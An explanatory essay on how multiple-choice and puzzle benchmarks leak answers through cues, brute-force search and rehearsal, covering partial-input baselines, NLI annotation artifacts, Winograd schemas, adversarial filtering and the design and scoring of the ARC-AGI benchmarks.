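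Grammar alone can give away the answer to a multiple-choice question. An example in *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* asks for the easiest way to get an update on medical information. The question uses the verb "is", and the options are books, medical journals, guidelines, the internet and newspapers. Only "the internet" is singular, so only it fits the verb. Writers tend to check the right answer against the question more carefully than the wrong ones, so an option that doesn't fit the grammar is usually wrong.

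The effect on marks seems modest. In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, students scored 66.2% on questions where the longest option was correct and 61.9% on questions without that flaw. But the two sets contained different questions, which may have varied in other ways. Negatively phrased questions were also easier than the rest, although the researchers had expected them to be harder.

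Some students are good at using cues. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two 24-question tests written to measure only this skill, on which 39 new medical students averaged about 65%. Carter (1986), in *Test‐Wiseness for Teachers and Students*, found that seventh-grade pupils used such cues proficiently, while their teachers seemed unaware of providing them.

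Examiners can write fewer flawed questions. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties* found that the share of questions with test-wiseness flaws in Spain's exam fell sharply between 2010 and 2011, then stayed at around 20%. Examiners can also run a simple partial-input test without a computer, by giving a colleague the options without the questions.

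### Current benchmarks with the question hidden

Many current AI benchmarks do badly on this test. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question (*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*). The last column below gives c, calculated from their results using the formula.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only | Minimum share with a cue |
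|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Three of these benchmarks were meant to improve on earlier ones. In the original TruthfulQA, the right answer was often the odd one out among four options. A later version reduced the options to two, which removed that cue but left others. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the number from four to ten. This made guessing harder, but the share of questions with a cue seems to have gone up, perhaps because the wrong options a model writes have a recognisable style.

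GoldenSwag is a cleaned subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag. When models with no special training see only the options, they score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But a model that Chandak and colleagues trained scored 93% on GoldenSwag from the options alone, compared with 87% on HellaSwag, so the cleaning worked only against partial-input baselines without special training.

Large models need no special training to beat chance. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks, and all of them scored well above guessing. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options. (It has no connection with the ARC puzzles made of coloured grids.)

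### Questions about images, without the images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the pictures. The models kept 70% to 80% of their usual scores on average. Models asked about a missing image often described it in confident detail.

The 70% to 80% figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 70% on a yes-or-no benchmark with the images, tossing a coin would score 50% on average, which is 71% of the model's score. Asadi and colleagues' experiment with chest X-rays is more convincing. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a radiology benchmark, without the X-rays. On a held-out set of questions, it beat every leading image model, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

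Later tests found similar problems. *MMGist* (2026) reports 66.7% accuracy without images on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) found that models could answer about half the questions in widely used video benchmarks from the text alone. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Google's Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task whose options had a fixed layout. Removing the images from some other tasks in the same study lowered models' scores by up to 60 percentage points, so those tasks did depend on the images.

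Designers can also create cues by the way they make a particular kind of item. Some benchmarks include questions that can't be answered from the image, to test whether a model will say so. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) found that in one set, a simple classifier could separate the unanswerable questions from the answerable ones perfectly by reading only the text, because the designers had made the unanswerable ones by deleting options or filling in a template. In another set, the unanswerable questions could be identified from their images, because the designers had masked part of each one.

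Some image benchmarks are hard to answer without the images. On the one in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored between 1% and 10% when the images were removed. Some designers now test for shortcuts while building a benchmark. For *MoGround* (2026), a model answered each candidate question with the image alone, with a caption alone and with both, and the designers dropped questions that didn't depend on the intended source. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark, includes one test without the image and another without the question.

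### Prior knowledge or a pattern in the test

A model that does well without the image may be using general knowledge or a pattern it has picked up in the test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) give examples of both in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. General knowledge about kitchens is enough to estimate the height of a refrigerator without seeing it. In VSI-Bench, a benchmark about videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is 2. In another benchmark, books were the nearer of two objects in 60 of the 64 questions that involved them.

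To tell these apart, they split a benchmark's questions into five groups. They train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four groups, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every group has been tested. Then they compare the result with the same model's score before training. The difference shows how much of the score comes from patterns in the benchmark.

On VSI-Bench, training raised the score from 24.7% to 42.7%. Training made almost no difference on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Success on MMMU without images therefore comes mostly from prior knowledge. The designer of VSI-Bench could vary the answers more, but that wouldn't help with MMMU, which needs questions whose answers a well-informed reader can't predict without the images.

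### Sentence pairs solved from one sentence

Two studies in 2018 made language researchers take the problem seriously. Both looked at natural language inference, in which a solver reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). For the largest dataset, SNLI, online workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each type for each caption. The hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal its type.

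In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on single words and pairs of words in the hypotheses, without the premises. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common answer. It got about 53% right on MultiNLI, which draws its premises from more varied sources, compared with 35% for the same baseline.

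The cues came from the workers' habits. An easy way to contradict a caption about people doing something is to write that they are asleep, so "sleeping" became a sign of contradiction. So did "cat", probably because many of the photos showed dogs. "Outdoors" suggested entailment, and the example in the workers' instructions had used that word. Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral.

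In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) gave a neural network only the hypotheses from ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI, and on six of the ten datasets it did better than always guessing the most common answer. Its improvement over that baseline was largest on datasets where people had been asked to write the hypotheses.

### An argument test that fell to chance

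A year later, researchers found that a model lost almost all of its score on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task when they removed a cue. In this task, the solver sees a claim and a reason, and picks the statement that connects them. For example, if the claim is that you should take an umbrella and the reason is that it's raining, the options might be "it is bad to get wet" and "it is good to get wet".

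In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on choosing which of two statements connects a reason to a claim. BERT reached 77% in its best run, close to the 80% that people without training averaged. When Niven and Kao hid the claim and the reason, BERT still reached 71%. The clearest cue was the word "not". In 64% of the items, only one of the two statements contained it, and that statement was correct 61% of the time.

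A solver that used only this cue and guessed on the other items would score about 57% (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). BERT must have combined it with many weaker cues, which a person checking the items one at a time would be unlikely to notice.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of every item with the claim turned into its opposite, so that the other statement became correct. Because each statement was now right once and wrong once, its wording alone could not indicate the answer. BERT's average accuracy fell to 50%, and its best run to 53%.

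The mirrored test contained other cues. When BERT was trained on mirrored items as well as the original ones, it beat chance again by using patterns that linked words in the claims to words in the statements.

### Heuristics that need both sentences

Hiding one of two sentences can't reveal a shortcut that depends on comparing them. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models judged a hypothesis to be true whenever all its words appeared in the premise. This shortcut gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the actor and the judge swap places in the premise.

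"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested whether models follow a simple rule, which is to assume that one sentence implies another if it contains all of the other's words. Its dataset, HANS, has 30,000 generated sentence pairs. The rule, or a narrower version of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right where the rule worked. Where it failed, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases. Guessing would have given 50%, so the low scores suggest that the models were following the rule.

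The MultiNLI training data had encouraged this shortcut. Among the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, the premise entailed the hypothesis in 2,158 and did not in 261. When the researchers added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. Linguists scored 97% on a sample of the test, so the sentences weren't unreasonably hard, but online workers scored only 76%.

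### Balanced pairs and the Winograd schemas

The mirrored arguments are balanced pairs, meaning two items that share nearly everything except the answer. The second version of VQA, an image benchmark, also does this by pairing each question with two similar images that lead to different answers.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque had built a whole test this way in 2010. In a Winograd schema, changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain that any cue outside the changed word favours the same answer in both versions, so relying on that cue gives the right answer exactly half the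 time.

Schemas are slow to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the first collection, managed about three an hour, and the standard set has only 273 sentences. The changed word can also hint at the answer. "Fast" suits a racing car better than a school bus, regardless of the rest of the sentence. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reports that earlier researchers had found such word associations in 13.5% of the standard set.

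No program did much better than chance on Winograd schemas in a 2016 contest, but by November 2019 the best score was 90.1%. Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the test's designers, concluded that solving the schemas doesn't show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that people would find clever techniques for this one type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Balanced pairs had ruled out many shortcuts, but they couldn't guarantee that a program used the ability the test was meant to measure.

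A designer who has both halves of each pair can score more strictly by giving a point only when the solver gets both right. A solver that relies on a cue found in both halves gives the same answer twice and scores nothing, while one that guesses scores 25%.

### Rewriting questions and removing the options

A contrast set consists of existing test items edited slightly so that the right answer changes, to check whether the solver's answer changes too. *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* (Bhullar, 2023) used contrast examples to show that a small model relied on cues in SNLI. Writing these examples takes a lot of manual work, and the writer has to suspect a cue before they can think of an edit to test it.

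Changing one option can sometimes expose a shortcut. A question in ARC asked what would best demonstrate a heat-producing reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Given only the options, Google's Gemini Pro chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the bottle.

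The designer can also remove the options. Chandak and colleagues recommend asking for a written answer and having another model compare it with the correct one. This gets rid of every cue in the options, but the score depends on the second model's judgement, and some questions make no sense without their options. A compromise is to show the options only after the model has finished reasoning. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance on written answers when the options were shown this way.

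### Filtering out the easy questions

Sakaguchi and colleagues tried to make Winograd-style questions in bulk. Online workers wrote 77,000, of which 53,000 passed a check by other workers. The researchers used 6,000 to adapt a language model, which then turned each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers. They filtered these questions as follows:

1. Train 64 simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, and have each one predict the answers to the rest.
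2. Score each question by how often the classifiers that hadn't trained on it got it right.
3. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 75%.
4. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify for removal.

This is called adversarial filtering, and it left 12,282 questions. One of the questions it removed described a monkey that loved the balls and ignored the blocks "because he found them exciting". A solver can match the positive word "exciting" with the balls, which the monkey loved. That match could be considered a cue or just ordinary understanding.

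People scored 94.0% on the resulting benchmark, WinoGrande, and the best model of 2019 scored 79.1%. GPT-4 later reached 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). Filtering had made the questions harder for the models of the time, but not permanently hard.

The filter also removed the twins of about a third of the remaining questions, so other cues were no longer guaranteed to cancel out. Gururangan and colleagues warn that filtering can also create cues. If a designer deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two types and become a cue for those.

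Some filters delete far too many questions. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This cut MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, from 1,042 questions to 240. But if three solvers guess independently on a question with five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), so many of the deleted questions may have been sound.

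With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full set but only 15.4% on the filtered one, which is worse than guessing. Because the filter keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the image, it favours questions with misleading wording. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

A simple way to test a filter is to remove the same number of questions at random and compare the results. Brown and colleagues deleted 54% of VSI-Bench using hand-written rules about predictable answers. For one model they had trained on similar questions, the gap between its scores with and without the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Random deletion left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions mattered. The rules also removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of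 the easy ones, which changed what the benchmark measured. They released the filtered set as a separate benchmark.

### When success without the full question is not a flaw

A partial-input baseline shows that a solver could use a cue, but a model that sees the whole question may still answer it properly, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the cue. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this point about models that may have ignored an image they were given. Better evidence comes from changing the cue while still showing the model the full question, as in HANS and the mirrored arguments.

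Gururangan and colleagues compared models' accuracy on the questions their one-sentence classifier had got right and on those it had got wrong. The best model they tested scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. It did better where there were cues, but 72.7% is still far above chance, so it did not rely on the cues alone.

A solver may also apply real skill to the part of the question it can see. Balepur and colleagues read 180 explanations that models gave for answers chosen from the options alone. Some relied on superficial cues, such as picking the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, the questions they reconstructed matched the original 83% of the time when they chose the right option and 9% of the time when they chose a wrong one. The explanations passed several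 consistency checks but may not fully reflect how the models reached their answers.

Working out a hidden question from its four answer options takes knowledge of science, so a school science test may still measure roughly what it should. But if a model can pass a test of reading X-rays without seeing the X-rays, passing doesn't show that it can read them.

### When a baseline finds nothing

A score close to chance doesn't prove that there are no cues. Suppose a designer's software marks each premise and each hypothesis with a red or blue dot, and the dots match when the answer is "yes" and differ when it is "no". Neither sentence alone gives away the answer, but anyone who sees both can get every answer from the dots. Feng and colleagues built a dataset on this principle, using code words instead of dots.

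"Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines" describes a milder case in SNLI. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the questions it had missed. One hypothesis said that a boy was crying, and the added noun was "camera". People smile at cameras in the training data, so the model correctly chose "contradiction" without reading the rest of the premise.

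A test can also miss a cue because of how the prompt is worded. The makers of Video-MME, a video benchmark, reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro got less than 15% right without the videos. *Watch Before You Answer* reports 41.4% for the same model, and attributes the difference mainly to prompts that led the model to refuse. GPT-5.1 also did worse in most categories when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question without mentioning the missing image. A designer should try several prompts and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

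Training a text-only model on a benchmark can reveal cues that prompting alone misses. Before this training, the text-only model of Brown and colleagues scored 24.2% on MMStar, whose makers selected questions that need the image, and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Both scores are close to guessing. After training on each benchmark's own text and answers, it scored 29.5% on MMStar and 39.1% on VSI-Bench.

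## Designing against brute-force search and rehearsal in the ARC puzzles

Even when a question has one answer and no telltale cues, a computer may solve it by brute force, trying every possibility, or by rehearsing on thousands of similar questions. The designers of the ARC puzzles have tried to block both shortcuts since 2019 and have rebuilt their benchmark twice.

### Finding a rule from a few examples

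The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver gets a new first grid and has to produce the second, with every cell correct. For instance, if shapes hang in mid-air in the first grids and lie at the bottom in the second, the rule is that objects fall.

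Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a solver learns something new, rather than how well it already does a particular job. The ARC tasks therefore need no language or facts about the world, only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects. Each task has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. Two people who tried the private tasks, which contestants never see, scored 97% and 98%.

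Nobody will solve these tasks by a blind guess. A 10-by-10 grid with 10 possible colours can look 10¹⁰⁰ different ways.

### How brute force solved half the tasks

The example pairs protect against guessing the wrong rule, but they also let a solver test any number of rules before answering. A programmer can write a library of simple grid operations, such as rotating, cropping and recolouring. A computer then tries them in every combination and keeps any that turns each example's first grid into its second. With 100 operations there are a million sequences of three, which a computer can test quickly.

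Brute-force search won the first ARC contest, in 2020, by solving about 20% of the private tasks. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly with variations of brute-force search. They concluded that nearly half the benchmark might reward computing power instead of abstract reasoning.

No single program came close to 49%. Each team had chosen its own library of operations, and with 913 teams, at least one had probably included the right operations for a given task. A designer should still give more weight to the pooled 49% than to the winning score, because the next entrant can combine all the teams' libraries.

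The organisers also used the same 100 private tasks in four contests between 2020 and 2024, and gave contestants an estimated 10,000 scores on them. Each score revealed a little about the hidden tasks, since contestants could see whether their latest change to a program had helped.

By the end of 2024, ARC-AGI-1 was close to its limit. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public training tasks, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The report comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the benchmark.

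### Longer rules, tested on people

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules longer. Some tasks apply several rules at once. Others require repeating a step many times, with each result depending on the one before, or use one part of the grid to show how the rule applies elsewhere. Longer rules take more computation to find by brute-force search. With a library of 100 operations, going from three steps to six raises the number of possible sequences from a million to a trillion.

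A designer can easily defeat computers by writing puzzles that nobody can solve, so the foundation tested its tasks on 407 members of the public. It kept a task only if at least two people had solved it, or part of it, within two attempts. The foundation calls the resulting set 100% solvable by humans because at least one person solved each task, but a typical person might not solve them all. Participants correctly solved 66% of the test grids they attempted.

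Chollet and colleagues ran older systems on both versions:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of the 2020 contest (brute-force search) | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Winner of the 2024 contest | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's o3, medium setting | 53.0% | 3.0% |

All three systems, including the search program, lost nearly all of their scores. The new tasks were harder for every system, so the table can't show how much of the drop came from blocking brute force.

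The redesign defeated the search programs of 2020, but a better one later did fairly well. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe this program, which contains no neural network and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each.

Contest teams largely solved ARC-AGI-2 less than two years after its release. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest entry of 2025 scored 24% at 20 cents per task. On 4 December 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

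### Rehearsing on lookalike tasks

Making every task unique stops a solver from memorising answers, but a solver can still learn what ARC tasks are generally like. A developer can ask a model to invent new tasks in the same style and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The developer can repeat this until the model has practised on millions of tasks. A private task whose rule was meant to be new may then closely resemble one the model has already seen.

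In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes that models have been trained on ARC data, whether or not developers intended it. One piece of evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the grids as numbers. The prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning used ARC's colours, green for 3 and magenta for 6.

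That is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC material, but much weaker evidence of deliberate rehearsal. ARC's public tasks had been online for years, and a model could have learned the colour code from them or from people's discussions of them. We also can't tell from the slip how much the exposure raised the model's score.

Other systems rehearsed openly. The winners of the 2025 contest trained a fairly small model on artificial tasks they had generated, which the rules allowed. Faisal reports that in 2026, a model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard with only 76 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than leading models have. A model that small presumably can't do much besides ARC tasks, so it's hard to read its score as a sign of general intelligence.

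ARC-AGI-2's designers unintentionally made rehearsal more useful. To make scores comparable, they matched the public and private tasks so closely that average human accuracy on the two sets differed by no more than one percentage point. This similarity also made the public tasks better practice for the private ones. For the third version, the foundation stopped matching the two sets so closely.

### Games without instructions

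ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to find out by acting what the keys do and how to win, and then complete a series of levels that combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help.

The designers also removed cues that players could recognise from elsewhere. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things such as keys, and green never means "go". The foundation uses a descriptive name for each game internally but shows the public only a four-character code, because the name might hint at the goal.

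Ten people tried each candidate game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. In all, 486 people tested 414 candidates, and 135 games made it into the benchmark.

### Checking that random play fails

A game that anyone can win by pressing keys at random doesn't test understanding. The foundation's program first played each game at random for up to 50,000 steps, to make sure that no level was easy to win by accident. It then had to play for 1,000,000 steps without beating any level after the first. Another million-step run covered all the levels and was also used to find crashes and other bugs.

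A million random steps without a win don't establish that a level meets the foundation's limit of 1 random win in 10,000 attempts. If an attempt lasts about 100 actions, a million steps make 10,000 attempts. Even if all of them fail, the true chance of winning could be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

It therefore also mapped the levels:

1. Start from the opening position and list the valid actions.
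2. Follow each action to the position it produces, and list the actions available there.
3. If two routes lead to the same position, treat them as one.
4. Mark the positions that win.
5. Continue until the map is complete or reaches a limit on time or size.

A computer can use a complete map to work out the chance that random play will win. For most positions, this is the average of the chances at the positions one action away. With a partial map, the designer can still find a lower bound by counting every unexplored branch as a loss, and an upper bound by counting every one as a win.

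The first level of one public game, ls20, has a random-win chance of exactly 1 in 355, or 28 times the limit. The designers tolerate this in opening levels, which exist to teach the controls, and give those levels little weight in the score.

These checks cover only random play. In the summer of 2025 the foundation held a preview contest with three public games and three hidden ones. The winner, which scored 12.58%, trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up, which scored 6.71%, built a map of positions much like the designers' own. Both searched for a winning combination far more efficiently than a random player, without necessarily understanding the game. The foundation relied on its scoring to deal with players like these.

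### Testing whether two games are different

To make rehearsal less useful, the designers wanted every game to differ from the others and from existing video games. As a practical test, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

Suppose the shortest program that solves each of two games has 200 lines. Together the programs have 400 lines, so the test flags the games only if a single program of 200 lines or fewer solves both. That can happen only if solving the second game as well as the first takes no extra lines. Two games that share half their solution would need 300 lines between them, only 25% fewer than 400, and would pass the test.

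Read strictly, the test catches only near-copies. Two games that share many ideas can pass it, even though practice on one would help with the other. A designer worried about rehearsal could set the threshold at a smaller saving, but would have to throw away more games.

### Private games unlike the public ones

The foundation published 25 of the games and kept 110 secret, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The private games are harder, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public set, so rehearsing the public games helps a solver less.

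The secret games form two sets of 55 each. The foundation uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, so there is a small risk that those games will leak. It keeps the "fully private" set for contests, where programs run without internet access.

The drawback is that scores on the public games mean little. To show this, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had made. The foundation's official leaderboard excludes public scores, but others still report them. NVIDIA (2026) announced that its agent system had raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. The 100% came from the public games, while the 30% matches the model's score on the harder semi-private games, so the two figures aren't comparable.

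*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by using the public games for both scores. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 85.1% with a different harness, the software around the model. The gain doesn't show how the system would do on unfamiliar games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) warns that a recent model may recognise a public game from its appearance even when testers hide its name, and that near-perfect results show only that systems have mastered the public set.

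### Scoring the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores how few actions a solver needs as well as whether it finishes. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI took, the basic score for the level is

(h/a)²

For a level that takes a person 10 actions, the scores are:

| AI's actions | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

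Without squaring, an AI that took 100 actions would score 10%. Squaring leaves little reward for a solver that gets through a level by trying everything.

The last row can't occur in official tests, because the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median. The foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished more slowly than that would earn at most 4%. But levels come in sequence, so a model that is stopped on one level can't attempt later ones.

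The baseline for each level is demanding because it is the median number of actions among only the people who completed that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. The score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A solver that finishes only the first three of five levels can get at most 6/15, or 40%, however fast it is.

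The designers worried about lucky exploits as well. If an AI found a way to finish a 20-action level in two actions, the basic formula would give it 10,000% and swamp every other result. They therefore set a cap of 1.15, but the *ARC-AGI-3* paper contradicts itself about how the cap works. The text says that the most a level can score is 115%. The printed formula is

min(1.15, h/a)²

which squares the cap too and allows 132%. *Schema* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, squares the ratio first and then applies the cap, which gives the 115% in the text.

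The difference can affect a result, because a high score on one level can make up for a low score on another. Suppose an AI reaches the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game. With a cap of 115%, it can take about 20% more actions than the human baseline on the last level and still score 100% for the game, while with a cap of 132%, it can take about 68% more. Benchmark designers can avoid this ambiguity by publishing a few worked examples that test the limits of the formula.

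Either version of the cap keeps one exploit from dominating the average, but it doesn't detect the exploit, which still gets more than full marks for its level.

### A harness that worked on one game and failed on another

During development, researchers at Duke University designed a harness around three public games that lets a model write Python code to look through its past moves. The foundation then tried the harness on public games the team hadn't seen. On a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

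The foundation concluded that the format wasn't what held the model back, since the model could evidently read the grids and send valid moves. It also concluded that engineered harnesses were a poor way to measure general progress, because the harness made no difference on BP35.

The second conclusion doesn't follow so easily, because TR87 was also new to the harness's designers, and their work still carried over to it. The results suggest that the model could solve some games once it had a good way to use its memory, but that others needed something more.

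The foundation takes its official scores from a plain harness that gives every model the same short instructions and no tools. For these scores, the foundation also bans any aid built with ARC in mind, because the score would otherwise partly measure the intelligence of whoever built the aid.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, none of the four leading models that the foundation tested scored more than 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. By the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%.

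In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which uses the memory features OpenAI offers customers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that, with the adapter and at its maximum effort setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The designers had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could complete the games.

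More results were available by December. Faisal reports scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which the table lists alongside those for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

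Rehearsal may have contributed to this rise. Developers can generate lookalike games just as they can generate lookalike grids, and the foundation cannot easily check what a company trained its model on. But the private games differ from the public ones, so practice on copies of the public games would probably not be enough for a score near 100%. GPT-6 Astra also recorded in its notes how each game's objects behaved and planned moves from those rules, as the designers had hoped a solver would.

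Leaked games probably don't explain all of the progress. In the 2026 contest, Tufa Labs scored 72.56% with a system that ran offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that Frieder's own entry scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents test ideas about a game's rules by trying a few moves at a time, and write down which ideas they have confirmed or ruled out. Contestants build such systems specially for ARC, so the scores show that AI can solve the private games but are weaker evidence of how it would cope with a different kind of task.

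The foundation doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### Whether search is a shortcut

Chollet and colleagues object to brute force because it can succeed without abstract reasoning. A person did much of the thinking behind the 2020 winner before the contest, by deciding which operations to put in its library. The program then only had to find the right combination. Its success depends on new tasks using operations that somebody has already thought of.

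Case and Danger argue that problem-solving is search. Their program looks for the shortest set of rules that explains the examples, using simple pattern detectors to decide what to try first instead of trying everything. They built some knowledge of objects and shapes into it, but ARC assumes that people bring such knowledge too. The program takes 30 seconds per task, so its results are also hard to attribute to raw computing power.

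The foundation has become more accepting of search. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "refinement is intelligence", referring to systems that propose, check and improve a solution. Frieder's agents do this on ARC-AGI-2 by writing a program for each task, testing it and revising it. People solve puzzles in a similar way, though they consider far fewer possibilities.

A designer can tell the cases apart by asking where the candidate solutions come from and how many the solver has to try. A solver shows the ability that ARC is meant to measure when it forms its own ideas about a new task and soon finds a good one. Trying millions of combinations from a list that a person prepared shows little of that ability.

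ARC-AGI-3 penalizes only some of this trial and error, because it counts moves in the game but not thinking or running code. In one unofficial test, GPT-6 Astra could run programs, and it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards and patrols. This let it search for a route without making a move. The approach seems legitimate, since the model first had to work out the rules that its program would use.

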